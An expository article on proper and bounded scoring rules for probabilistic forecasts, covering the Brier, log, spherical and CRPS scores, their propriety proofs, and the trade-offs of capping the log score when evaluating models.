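# Proper scoring rules for probabilistic forecasts, and how bounded scores are used to evaluate models

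## What is a scoring rule, and when does it reward an honest forecast?

A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast stated as probabilities and the actual outcome, and returns a number that grades the forecast. The idea comes from meteorology, where a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains. Economists use scoring rules to elicit people's beliefs, and forecasting tournaments use them to grade entrants. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Statisticians also fit models by minimising a score. Maximum likelihood, the most popular way to estimate a probability distribution, amounts to minimising the log score.

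A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is bounded if the penalty for any single outcome can't exceed a fixed amount. This limit lets an evaluator draw firm conclusions from a finite number of forecasts. A rule can have either property without the other. The Brier score has both, while the log score is proper but its penalty has no upper limit.

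Some authors treat a score as a reward to maximise, and others treat it as a loss to minimise. Changing the sign converts one into the other. All the scores below are losses, so lower is better.

### One forecast of rain

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. It will either rain (y = 1) or stay dry (y = 0). We never observe the real probability of rain, so we can't score the forecast by its distance from that probability. We have to calculate the score from the stated probability f and the outcome y.

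The obvious score is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast f and the outcome y. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports 0.7, the loss is 0.3 when it rains and 0.7 when it does not, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the same forecaster reports 1, the loss is 0 when it rains and 1 when it does not, so the expected loss is only 0.30. For any report f, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f = 0.7 − 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not therefore does best by claiming to be certain of it, and the public can no longer tell a 55% day from a 95% day.

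In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters end up "hedging" or "playing the system" because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The expected loss rises to 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 or 0.9, and to 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

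### Definitions and the standard scores

A forecast distribution is a list f = (f₁, …, fₘ) of probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of m outcomes of which exactly one will occur. A scoring rule S assigns the loss S(f, i) to forecast f when outcome i occurs. If outcomes follow the distribution p, the average loss is the expected score:

S(f, p) = p₁S(f, 1) + … + pₘS(f, m)

The rule S is proper if S(p, p) ≤ S(f, p) for every p and every f. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when f = p. Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term in 1968, according to Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became an influential journal article in 2007. A rule that gives every forecast the same score is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes. It is not strictly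 proper, because an honest forecast scores no better than a dishonest one.

The mathematics of this definition is the same whether p is the forecaster's belief or the distribution that outcomes actually follow. Under the first reading, propriety is about incentives, since forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. The second reading is about evaluation and means that no model can be expected to beat the true distribution over many outcomes.

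Four scores turn up constantly:

- The Brier score is the sum over all outcomes of the squared gap between forecast and result, (1 − fᵢ)² for the outcome i that occurred plus fⱼ² for each of the others. For yes/no events many writers keep only the event's own term, (f − y)², which is exactly half as large.
- The log score is −ln fᵢ, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what occurred.
- The spherical score, written as a loss, is 1 − fᵢ/√(f₁² + … + fₘ²). The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the forecast, drawn as an arrow, and the axis of the outcome that occurred.
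- The zero-one score is 0 if the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurs and 1 if it does not. When k outcomes tie for the highest probability and one of them occurs, the loss is 1 − 1/k.

The Brier, log and spherical scores are strictly proper, but the zero-one score is only proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 has an expected zero-one loss of 0.3 whether they report 0.7, 0.51 or 1, because the score depends only on which outcome they rate as more likely.

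The log score is also local: the loss depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, it is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant (Border sets the proof as an exercise). The linear score 1 − fᵢ, which is equivalent to the absolute error, is also local, so this result shows that it isn't strictly proper.

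Gneiting and Raftery discuss an improper rule that had recently attracted attention among statisticians as a criterion for choosing between models. For a single observation x, it adds the squared error, (m − x)², to the forecast's variance v, where m is the forecast's mean. The best forecast under this criterion has zero variance, which treats the outcome as certain however uncertain it really is. If the true mean is μ and the true variance is σ², the expected loss is σ² + (m − μ)² + v, which is smallest when m = μ and v = 0. The criterion can look sensible because it seems to penalise both error and vagueness. The linear score fails in a similar way for continuous quantities. If the true distribution is standard normal, a flat forecast over the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 puts an average density of about 0.38 on the value that occurs, compared with about 0.28 for the true distribution, even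 though the flat forecast gives zero probability to values that occur more than half the time.

### Why the Brier score is strictly proper

The proof takes three lines of algebra. Start with the loss when outcome i occurs. Expanding (1 − fᵢ)² and adding the other squares gives

S(f, i) = 1 − 2fᵢ + Σfⱼ²

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Now average over i with the true probabilities. Only the middle term depends on i, so

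S(f, p) = 1 − 2Σpⱼfⱼ + Σfⱼ²

Finally add Σpⱼ² and subtract it again. Three of the terms combine into a perfect square:

S(f, p) = (1 − Σpⱼ²) + Σ(fⱼ − pⱼ)²

The forecaster cannot change the first bracket, because it contains only p. The second part is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when every fⱼ equals pⱼ. Any forecast other than p therefore has a higher expected loss than p.

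Brier did not publish this argument. His note states, and calls it easy to show, that a forecaster who must say the same thing on every occasion scores best by stating the observed frequencies, with an average loss of 1 − Σpⱼ². He illustrates this with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19; it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could have scored 0.42 by saying 0.3 every day, or 0.44 by saying 0.2. The algebra is the same with probabilities in place of frequencies, but Brier only asserts the general point that the score encourages unbiased probabilities. Border accepts the usual account that Brier settled whether strictly proper rules exist, but admits to finding the argument hard to follow.

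The note also describes how the score was received at the Weather Bureau, where one section had tried it for several months on rain forecasts for six-hour periods. There was some criticism at first, most of which Brier attributed to misunderstanding or to the forecasters' disillusionment at discovering how rarely they could forecast rain with much confidence.

### Entropy plus divergence

The last line of the proof splits the expected score into a part that no forecast can change and a part due to the forecast's error. Every proper score splits this way. The entropy of the score is the expected loss of the true distribution itself, H(p) = S(p, p). The divergence is whatever a forecast loses on top of that, d(f, p) = S(f, p) − H(p). Rearranging,

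S(f, p) = H(p) + d(f, p)

This equation is true by definition. The scoring rule is proper if d is never negative, and strictly proper if d is also zero only when f = p. For the Brier score, the entropy is 1 − Σpⱼ² and the divergence is the squared distance between f and p.

For the log score, write ln(1/fᵢ) as ln(1/pᵢ) + ln(pᵢ/fᵢ) and average:

Σpᵢ ln(1/fᵢ) = Σpᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) + Σpᵢ ln(pᵢ/fᵢ)

The first sum on the right is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence cannot be negative because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. With x = fᵢ/pᵢ, this inequality shows that minus the divergence, Σpᵢ ln(fᵢ/pᵢ), is at most Σ(fᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both lists add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when every fᵢ equals pᵢ, so the log score is strictly proper too.

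That result goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper reprinted in 1992 (Good, 1992), he suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned the connection with information theory. The paper grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, so the two most widely used scores appeared within about two years of each other.

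Now take numbers. Let the true distribution over three outcomes be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The Brier entropy is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. The gaps between forecast and truth are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the divergence is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, and the forecast should expect a loss of 0.52. The same sum for the other scores, with natural logarithms, gives:

| Score | Entropy | Divergence | Expected score of the forecast |
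|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (full form) | 0.460 | 0.060 | 0.520 |
| Log | 0.802 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Spherical | 0.265 | 0.037 | 0.302 |
| Zero-one | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Most of each total is entropy. An evaluator who does not know p sees only the total, so they cannot tell from one average whether a forecaster is poor or the subject is hard to predict. The zero-one score does not penalize the error, because the forecast still gives the highest probability to the most likely outcome.

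The forecast has a Brier loss of 0.38 if the first outcome occurs, 0.78 if the second does and 0.98 if the third does. The true distribution would lose 0.14, 1.14 and 1.34. The second or third outcome occurs three times in ten, and the true distribution then has the higher loss because it put more weight on the first. Propriety concerns only the average score, so a single score, or a handful of them, can easily favour the wrong forecaster.

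A divergence is not always symmetric, though the word suggests a distance. The Brier score's divergence behaves like a squared distance, so it stays the same when the truth and the forecast are swapped. The log score's divergence changes, from 0.085 to 0.092 in the example.

### Adjustments that break the incentive

Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant c and adding any amount that depends only on the outcome leaves the best report unchanged. The divergence becomes c times the old one, as Dawid (2007) explains in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, and the entropy becomes c times the old one plus the average of the added amount. The two forms of the Brier score for yes/no events differ only by a factor of 2. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 in the one-term form and 0.42 in the full form, so a "Brier score of 0.2" is ambiguous unless the form is specified.

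Dividing a proper score by a quantity that depends on the outcome can make it improper. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average loss with that of a reference forecast, typically the historical frequency. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the two losses. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For example, a forecaster might believe the chance of rain on a single day is 0.7 when the reference forecast is 0.4. The reference loses 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry, so the division magnifies errors more on dry days than on wet ones. The forecaster gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.51 instead of 0.7. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging against the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

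The incentive to forecast honestly also depends on what the forecaster cares about. The definition assumes that they want only to minimize their expected loss. They may have a different goal if, for example, their employer dismisses anyone whose one-term Brier loss on a forecast exceeds 0.4. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and says so loses 0.49 if it stays dry, so they face a 0.3 probability of dismissal. If they say 0.6, their loss can't exceed 0.36 and their job is safe. The score is still strictly proper, but the dismissal rule gives them a reason to misreport their belief.

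### Every proper score comes from a concave curve

We have so far proved each rule proper separately, but a single theorem covers them all. John McCarthy stated a version in 1956 without proof, and Savage gave the classic account for a finite number of outcomes in 1971. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's result using convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a simpler and more general form.

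In the language of losses, and leaving aside some conditions about infinite values, the theorem is this. A scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a concave function H of the forecast such that

S(f, i) = H(f) + hᵢ(f) − Σfⱼhⱼ(f)

where h(f) lists the slopes of a flat surface that touches H at f and never dips below it. The rule is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, that is, has no straight stretches. The function H is the entropy of the score.

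With a yes/no event all of this fits into one picture. Draw the probability of the event along the horizontal axis from 0 to 1, and above it a curve H that bends downwards like an arch. A forecaster reports f. Draw the tangent to the arch at f and extend it to both edges. Its height at the right edge is the loss if the event occurs, and its height at the left edge is the loss if it does not:

S(f, 1) = H(f) + (1 − f)H′(f)

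S(f, 0) = H(f) − fH′(f)

If the true probability is p, the expected loss is the average of the two heights weighted by p and 1 − p, which is the line's height at p. A tangent to an arch lies above it everywhere except where they touch. So the expected loss is at least H(p), and it equals H(p) when f = p. The vertical gap between the line and the arch at p is the divergence.

For the one-term Brier score, the arch is H(p) = p(1 − p), with slope 1 − 2p. A forecaster who reports 0.5 gets the tangent at the top, a flat line at height 0.25, and loses 0.25 whatever happens. If the true probability is 0.7, the arch is 0.21 high there and the gap between it and the line is 0.04, which is (0.7 − 0.5)². A report of 0.9 gives a line that falls from 0.81 at p = 0 to 0.01 at p = 1. At p = 0.7, its height is also 0.25.

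The converse also holds, so the theorem covers every proper rule. Under any proper rule, the expected loss from a given report is a straight line when plotted against p, the probability the forecaster believes. Because the rule is proper, the line for reporting p is the lowest at p. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, and each line touches that edge at its own report, so the lines are tangents to a concave curve.

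Readers who turn to Gneiting and Raftery will find the picture upside down, because their scores are rewards: the curve is convex and the tangents lie below it. (At one point they print the yes/no Brier entropy as 2p(1 − p), which has the sign for losses.)

Any arch drawn this way gives a proper score, and its shape determines what the score is sensitive to. The zero-one score comes from an arch with two straight sides, the smaller of p and 1 − p. Every report between 0.5 and 1 has the same tangent, which is the right side of the arch, so the score treats forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 identically, whatever the outcome.

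Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scores can be built from practical decisions, a result Gneiting and Raftery restate. Suppose that protection against rain costs t, and that getting wet without it costs 1. Someone who trusts the forecast f buys protection when f is above t. If they don't buy and it rains, they lose 1 − t more than they had to. If they buy and it stays dry, they waste t. Adding up these regrets over all values of t, with some weight on each value, gives a proper score. Under mild continuity conditions, every proper score for yes/no events can be built this way. Equal weight on all values of t gives the Brier score. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 1/2 and grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1, gives the log score. The log score therefore suits someone who cares a great deal about decisions that depend on very small or very large probabilities.

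Because the weights differ, two strictly proper scores can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1, and one forecaster says 0.02 while another says 0.2. The one-term Brier divergences are 0.0064 and 0.0100, so the first forecast ranks higher. But the log divergences are about 0.084 and 0.037, so under the log score the second ranks higher. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they conclude that the choice of score has to depend on the application.

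The arch of the log score meets the horizontal axis at a right angle, so its tangents at 0 and 1 are vertical and have no finite height at the opposite edge. This corresponds to the infinite loss of a forecaster who gave probability 0 to something that then happened. Gneiting and Raftery handle this case by allowing infinite slopes at the two ends. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021) develops a theory of linear functions that can take infinite values, which treats vertical tangents in the same way as ordinary ones, and applies it to the characterisation of proper scores. The Brier arch doesn't need this treatment because its slope is 1 at 0 and −1 at 1, and its largest possible one-term loss is 1.

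## Which scoring rules are bounded, and what does a bound cost?

The Brier, spherical and zero-one scores are bounded. The log score is unbounded because a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite loss. Lists of bounded scores often mistakenly include the log score alongside the Brier score.

| Score | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Forecasts with the largest loss |
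|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (full form) | 0 | 2 | Certainty in an outcome that did not occur |
| Brier (one-term form, yes/no) | 0 | 1 | Certainty in the wrong answer |
| Spherical | 0 | 1 | Zero probability for what occurred |
| Zero-one | 0 | 1 | Any forecast whose favourite did not occur |
| Log | 0 | No limit | The loss goes to infinity as the probability of what occurred goes to zero |

A forecaster gets the maximum Brier score of 2 only by assigning probability 1 to an outcome that doesn't occur. One who assigns probability 0 to the outcome that occurs and 1/9 to each of nine others scores 1 + 9 × (1/9)², or about 1.11.

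For yes/no events, a score is bounded exactly when the weights it places on the practical decisions described above have a finite total. At each cost of protection t, someone who forecast 0 and got wet has a regret of 1 − t, and someone who forecast 1 and stayed dry has a regret of t. These regrets sum to 1 at every t, so the score's two worst losses add up to its total weight. The Brier score is bounded because its weight is constant, while the log score is unbounded because its weight, 1/(t(1 − t)), has an infinite total.

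Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, study guarantees that hold under every bounded proper rule at once, and they leave the log score out because its loss can be infinite. Their examples of bounded, strictly proper rules are the quadratic (Brier) rule, a family that generalises the spherical score, and a power family. With a constant added so that a perfect forecast loses nothing, the power rule is

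S(f, i) = (1 − fᵢ^(α−1))/(α − 1) − (1 − Σfⱼ^α)/α

where α is any number above 1. Setting α = 2 gives half the full Brier score. A little algebra shows that the largest loss is 1/(α − 1), and that the rule turns into the log score as α falls towards 1. So a bounded, strictly proper rule can come as close to the log score as anyone likes, but its range grows without limit on the way: 10 at α = 1.1 and 100 at α = 1.01. A wider range also means wider error bars, which the next section works out.

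Economists sometimes use "bounded" in a weaker sense. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) limits only an honest forecaster's expected payment, whereas earlier work by Hartline and colleagues limited every payment. The log score meets the weaker condition, because a forecast that matches the true distribution over m outcomes has an expected log loss of at most ln m, or 0.69 for a yes/no event. An evaluator needs a limit on every score, because the forecasts being evaluated may be badly wrong.

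### Why many people prefer the log score anyway

With three or more outcomes, only the log score is both local and strictly proper. The log score is unbounded, so a bounded rule has to give up one of those properties.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, found this while designing tests in which students attach a probability to each possible answer. The proof for three outcomes is short. Suppose the loss is g(fᵢ) for some smooth function g. The expected loss is then

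p₁g(f₁) + p₂g(f₂) + p₃g(1 − f₁ − f₂)

If the rule is proper, this is lowest at f = p, so its slopes with respect to f₁ and f₂ must both be zero there. That gives p₁g′(p₁) = p₃g′(p₃) and p₂g′(p₂) = p₃g′(p₃). Both equations must hold for every p, so x·g′(x) must be the same number for all x. Therefore g(x) must be a multiple of ln x plus a constant.

The argument fails with two outcomes, because the only condition left is pg′(p) = (1 − p)g′(1 − p). The one-term Brier score, with g(x) = (1 − x)², satisfies this condition because both sides equal −2p(1 − p). Locality also doesn't restrict the score here, since the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

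McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) showed that the theorem does not need g to be smooth. Other papers, including *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014), usually credit the theorem to Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), although the discrete version is thirteen years older. Bernardo wanted to show that choosing an experiment for the information it is expected to yield is a special case of maximising expected utility. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) quotes his argument that a judge of a scientist's final conclusions should look only at the probability the scientist gave to a small interval around the true value.

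One of McCutcheon's arguments for locality draws on Bayesian statistics, where an observation favours whichever hypothesis gave it the higher probability. He thinks a measure of accuracy should agree, but the Brier score sometimes does not. Suppose one forecast is (0.5, 0.5, 0), another is (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), and the first outcome occurs. The first forecast gave that outcome more probability, but its full Brier loss is worse, at 0.50 against 0.454 for the second.

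He also describes an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks a rolled die would show a six with probability 1/3, and Beatrice thinks 1/2. Their forecasts for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are therefore (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). If the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier loss is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, even though they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. Both have a log loss of 0.357.

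Amy's complaint about that one score is fair, but the Brier score doesn't put her at a disadvantage on average. If she is right about the die, her expected loss is 0.460, lower than Beatrice's 0.465. This follows from the Brier score being strictly proper.

With logarithms to base 2, the log score is also the number of bits of information the forecaster gains on learning the outcome. A forecaster who said 1/4 for rain gains 2 bits if it rains, because the probability they give to rain rises fourfold, from 1/4 to 1, and about 0.415 bits if it stays dry. The losses from a series of forecasts add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes this interpretability central to its case for always including the log score in an evaluation, and argues that the non-local alternatives it considers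 have no comparably direct meaning.

The Brier score is fairly close to local. When outcome i occurs, its loss is 1 − 2fᵢ + Σfⱼ². The outcome affects the loss only through fᵢ, because the last term is the same whatever happens. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes the whole class of proper rules with this structure. The last term penalizes concentrated forecasts, and without it the Brier score would be the linear score, which is improper.

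*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) characterises rules under a looser definition of locality, which lets the score also depend on the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. Some of these rules are bounded. For example, one such rule scores forecasts over three ordered outcomes: dry, drizzle and downpour. If it stays dry or drizzles, the rule applies the one-term Brier score to the forecast's probability of drizzle given that one of those two occurs. If it drizzles or pours, the rule does the same for drizzle against downpour, so the loss when it drizzles is the sum of the two. For forecasts that give every outcome some probability, this rule is strictly proper, no loss exceeds 2, and the score on a dry day does not use the probability of a downpour. The theorem therefore rules out bounded scores only under the strictest definition of locality.

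### Three ways to cap the log score

An evaluator who likes the log score but can't accept infinite scores may try to modify it. The results in this part are derived from the definitions, not taken from published findings, and use natural logarithms.

The simplest way to bound the log loss, −ln f, is to set a floor of 0.01 on f, the probability given to what happened, so that any lower f incurs a loss of −ln 0.01. The loss then never exceeds about 4.605, but the rule is no longer proper. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.02. A forecaster who reports 0.02 expects to lose 0.02 × 3.912 + 0.98 × 0.0202, or about 0.098. A forecaster who reports zero loses 4.605 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.092. Anyone who believes the probability is below about 0.027 does best by reporting zero. A lower floor shrinks this range but doesn't remove it, because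 the cut-off stays at roughly 2.7 times the floor.

A floor works less well when there are many outcomes. With 1,000 equally likely outcomes and the same floor, an honest forecaster loses 4.605 every time, while someone who picks an outcome at random and gives it a probability of 1 loses 4.600 on average.

Clipping is similar but works better. The evaluator moves a yes/no forecast to the nearest point of a fixed interval, say 0.01 to 0.99, before scoring it. A report of zero becomes 0.01, so the forecaster incurs a loss of 0.01 even when the event doesn't happen. In the example above, clipping raises the expected loss from reporting zero to 0.102, which is more than the expected loss from an honest report. The clipped score is proper because the expected log loss falls steadily as the scored forecast approaches the true probability, and an honest report is always scored at the permitted value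 closest to that probability. It is not strictly proper, since reports of 0.009, 0.002 and 0 all get the same score.

Clipping needs more care with three or more outcomes. Raising every smaller probability to 0.01 and then dividing by the total so that they sum to 1 makes the rule slightly improper. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.495, 0.005), a forecaster can raise their expected score by about 0.00002 by reporting zero for the last outcome and scaling up the other two. To keep the rule proper, the evaluator has to replace each report with the permitted forecast that has the smallest log divergence from it.

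Another way to bound the log score is to mix the report with the uniform distribution. With a 10% mixture and a yes/no event, a report of f becomes 0.9f + 0.05, so the scored forecast lies between 0.05 and 0.95 and the loss cannot exceed 3.0. The forecaster wants the mixture to equal their belief, so they exaggerate their report. If their belief is 0.9, their best report is (0.9 − 0.05)/0.9, or 0.944. If it is above 0.95, their best report is 1.

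This matters even when nobody is gaming the score, such as when an evaluator applies it to a finished model. If the true probability is 0.9, a model that predicts 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.332 after mixing, while an overconfident model that predicts 0.944 has an expected loss of 0.325. The overconfident model scores better because the loss is computed on the mixture, and its mixture is closer to 0.9. Clipping is the only one of the three patches under which forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs.

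### Normalising the difference between two forecasters

Someone who only wants to compare two forecasters can try to limit the size of the score difference instead. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) proves its main theorems for bounded scores and, in an appendix, uses Winkler's (1994) normalised score to relax that condition.

For a yes/no event, let the two forecasts be p and q, and let y* be the outcome to which p gives more probability than q does. Written as a loss for the first forecaster, the normalised score is

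N = (S(p, y) − S(q, y)) / (S(q, y*) − S(p, y*))

Winkler's score is bounded on one side only, unless the evaluator also keeps forecasts away from 0 and 1. If y* occurs, N is −1 however large the raw difference was. If the other outcome occurs, N is positive and has no upper limit. Under the log score with q = 0.5, for example, N is 5.7 when p = 0.99 and the event does not happen, and 12.3 when p = 0.9999. Normalising can also remove the bound from a bounded score. Under the one-term Brier score, N becomes (p + q)/(2 − p − q) when the higher forecast p turns out wrong, which is 17 for forecasts of 0.99 and 0.9.

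The divisor is positive and does not depend on the outcome, so on any single event the expected N favours the same forecaster as the expected raw difference. Over many events, dividing changes how much each event counts, so the average N and the average raw difference can favour different forecasters. The divisor also depends on the report, so a forecaster can improve their expected score by misreporting their belief. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes 0.9 and faces a rival at 0.5 has an expected N of −0.67 if they report 0.9, and −0.80 if they report 0.51. Winkler's score may help an evaluator compare existing forecasts, but it would be a bad basis for paying forecasters.

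### Very small probabilities

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, and it happens. Their one-term Brier losses are 0.980 and 0.9998, while their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2. The second forecaster's probability was a hundred times smaller, but their Brier loss is only about 0.02 higher.

Every bounded rule has some version of this problem. Under a proper yes/no rule, the loss when the event happens never falls as the forecast probability gets smaller. If the loss is also bounded, it has to level off, so all sufficiently small probabilities get nearly the same loss. The evaluator can choose where the loss levels off. In this example, the power rule with α = 1.1 gives losses of 3.7 and 6.0, which preserves much more of the distinction, but its range is ten times that of the one-term Brier score.

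The difference in Brier loss is also small on average. If the true chance is 0.01, a forecast of 0.0001 adds about 0.0001 to the expected one-term Brier loss and 0.036 to the expected log loss. An evaluator would need many forecasts to detect the Brier increase.

The same issue arises when a forecaster must decide whether to gather more evidence. Chen and Yu ask which rule gives the forecaster the strongest incentive to do so in the worst case. Suppose the forecaster is predicting tosses of a coin of unknown bias and currently gives heads a probability of x. Under the Brier score, the expected gain from watching one more toss is roughly proportional to x(1 − x), so after the same number of tosses it is about 25 times smaller at x = 0.99 than at x = 0.5. Under the log score, the gain hardly depends on x. Chen and Yu prove that the log score is optimal in this setting, and that the quadratic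 score is optimal when they assume only that the variance of the forecaster's beliefs shrinks as evidence accumulates.

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the log score should be rejected because it is too sensitive to very small probabilities. In a 1998 paper that McCutcheon quotes, he complains that wrongly giving zero probability to something extremely improbable becomes "an unforgivable sin". He also calls a rule hypersensitive if two forecasts can be arbitrarily close, with every probability above zero, and still differ in expected loss by an arbitrarily large amount, as they can under the log score. He worries that in practice a theory rarely gives good grounds for choosing 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, yet that choice can decide which of two theories scores better.

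Shuford and his co-authors had raised the problem of infinity in 1966. Having shown that only the log score is local, they judged it impossible to use in practice, and asked "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" (Their scores were rewards.)

McCutcheon defends the unbounded log score. If an event occurs that a forecaster gave a one-in-a-trillion chance, the penalty is only about 40 bits, which he considers manageable. He also considers an infinite penalty reasonable for a forecaster who really gives an event zero probability, because that person would accept any bet against it and go on losing. On hypersensitivity, he replies that it makes little difference on average when a few outcomes are likely and the rest are very rare, as long as the forecaster's probabilities are at least modestly realistic. The arithmetic supports this. If the true chance that a coin lands on its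 edge is 10⁻⁵, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ adds only about 0.0001 to the expected log loss. To add 10 to the expected loss on an event with a true chance of 0.01, a forecaster would have to give it a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

But an evaluator scores models on a finite set of outcomes, not in expectation. Suppose one model beats another by 0.01 in log loss on each of 999 events. On the thousandth, the first model assigned the actual outcome a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the second assigned it 10⁻⁵. The first model's log loss on that event is 11.5 higher, so it finishes behind overall. The two models' Brier scores on the same event differ by only 0.00002. If both tiny probabilities were arbitrary, Selten is right that an arbitrary choice determined which model ranked higher.

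In defending the infinite penalty, McCutcheon also assumes that a reported zero expresses a belief, but it is often an artefact. A model that estimates probabilities by running 100 simulations will assign zero to a 1% event more than a third of the time, and if one such event happens, the model's average log loss is infinite. The log score seems the better choice when forecasts of rare events rest on real evidence and mistakes about them do serious harm. When small probabilities are mostly rounding or guesswork, a bounded score loses little useful information.

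### Continuous outcomes

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the log score uses the forecast's density at the observed value and is unbounded in both directions. Density has no upper limit, so the loss has no lower limit. A normal forecast centred on the outcome with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a loss of about −6, and a smaller standard deviation would lower it further.

The most popular alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. For each threshold x, take the one-term Brier loss for the event that the outcome y is at most x, and then add up the losses over all thresholds:

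CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The score is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it is unbounded when the outcome can be any real number. For example, a forecast of 0 for an outcome of 1,000 has a loss of 1,000.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is bounded when the forecast and the outcome must both lie between known limits a and b. The integrand is zero outside that interval and at most 1 inside it, so the loss lies between 0 and b − a. A forecaster loses the full b − a by being certain of one end when the outcome falls at the other. If only the outcomes are limited, the loss is unbounded, because a forecast can still put its probability arbitrarily far away. An evaluator who can't impose both limits can multiply the integrand by a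 positive weight function with a finite integral. The weighted score is still a sum of Brier scores, so it remains strictly proper, and the loss cannot exceed the integral of the weight function.

The CRPS gives credit for near misses. Waghmare and Ziegel count this among its advantages, along with its ability to score forecasts that have no density, such as the sets of simulations that weather services issue. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* objects that the CRPS favours outcomes near the forecast's median, however little probability the forecast put there. Suppose a forecast splits its probability equally between 9–11 degrees and 19–21 degrees, spread evenly within each range. An outcome of 15, which the forecast ruled out, gives a CRPS of 2.33, which is better than the 2.58 for an outcome of 10, in the middle of one of the predicted ranges. This doesn't make the CRPS improper, though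 it looks odd, because propriety concerns competing forecasts of the same quantity and the example compares two outcomes under one forecast.

The same paper's other objection is that a change of scale, such as taking logarithms, can reverse the order in which the CRPS ranks two forecasts. If 100 mm of rain falls, a point forecast of 40 mm has an error of 60 mm and one of 170 mm has an error of 70 mm, so the 40 mm forecast ranks higher. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the errors are 0.40 and 0.23, so the 170 mm forecast ranks higher. The log score avoids this because a smooth change of scale adds the same amount to every forecast's loss.

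The CRPS is one of the kernel scores, each of which is built from a function h(x, y) that measures how unlike two values are and meets a mathematical condition that makes the score proper. The loss is the average of h between the outcome and random draws from the forecast, minus half the average of h between pairs of independent draws. Setting h(x, y) = |x − y| gives the CRPS. The score is bounded whenever h is, because the loss cannot exceed the largest value of h. Waghmare and Ziegel mention the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels as bounded examples. In the Gaussian case, h can be written as 1 − exp(−(x − y)²/λ), which keeps the loss between 0 and 1 even when the outcome can be any real number.

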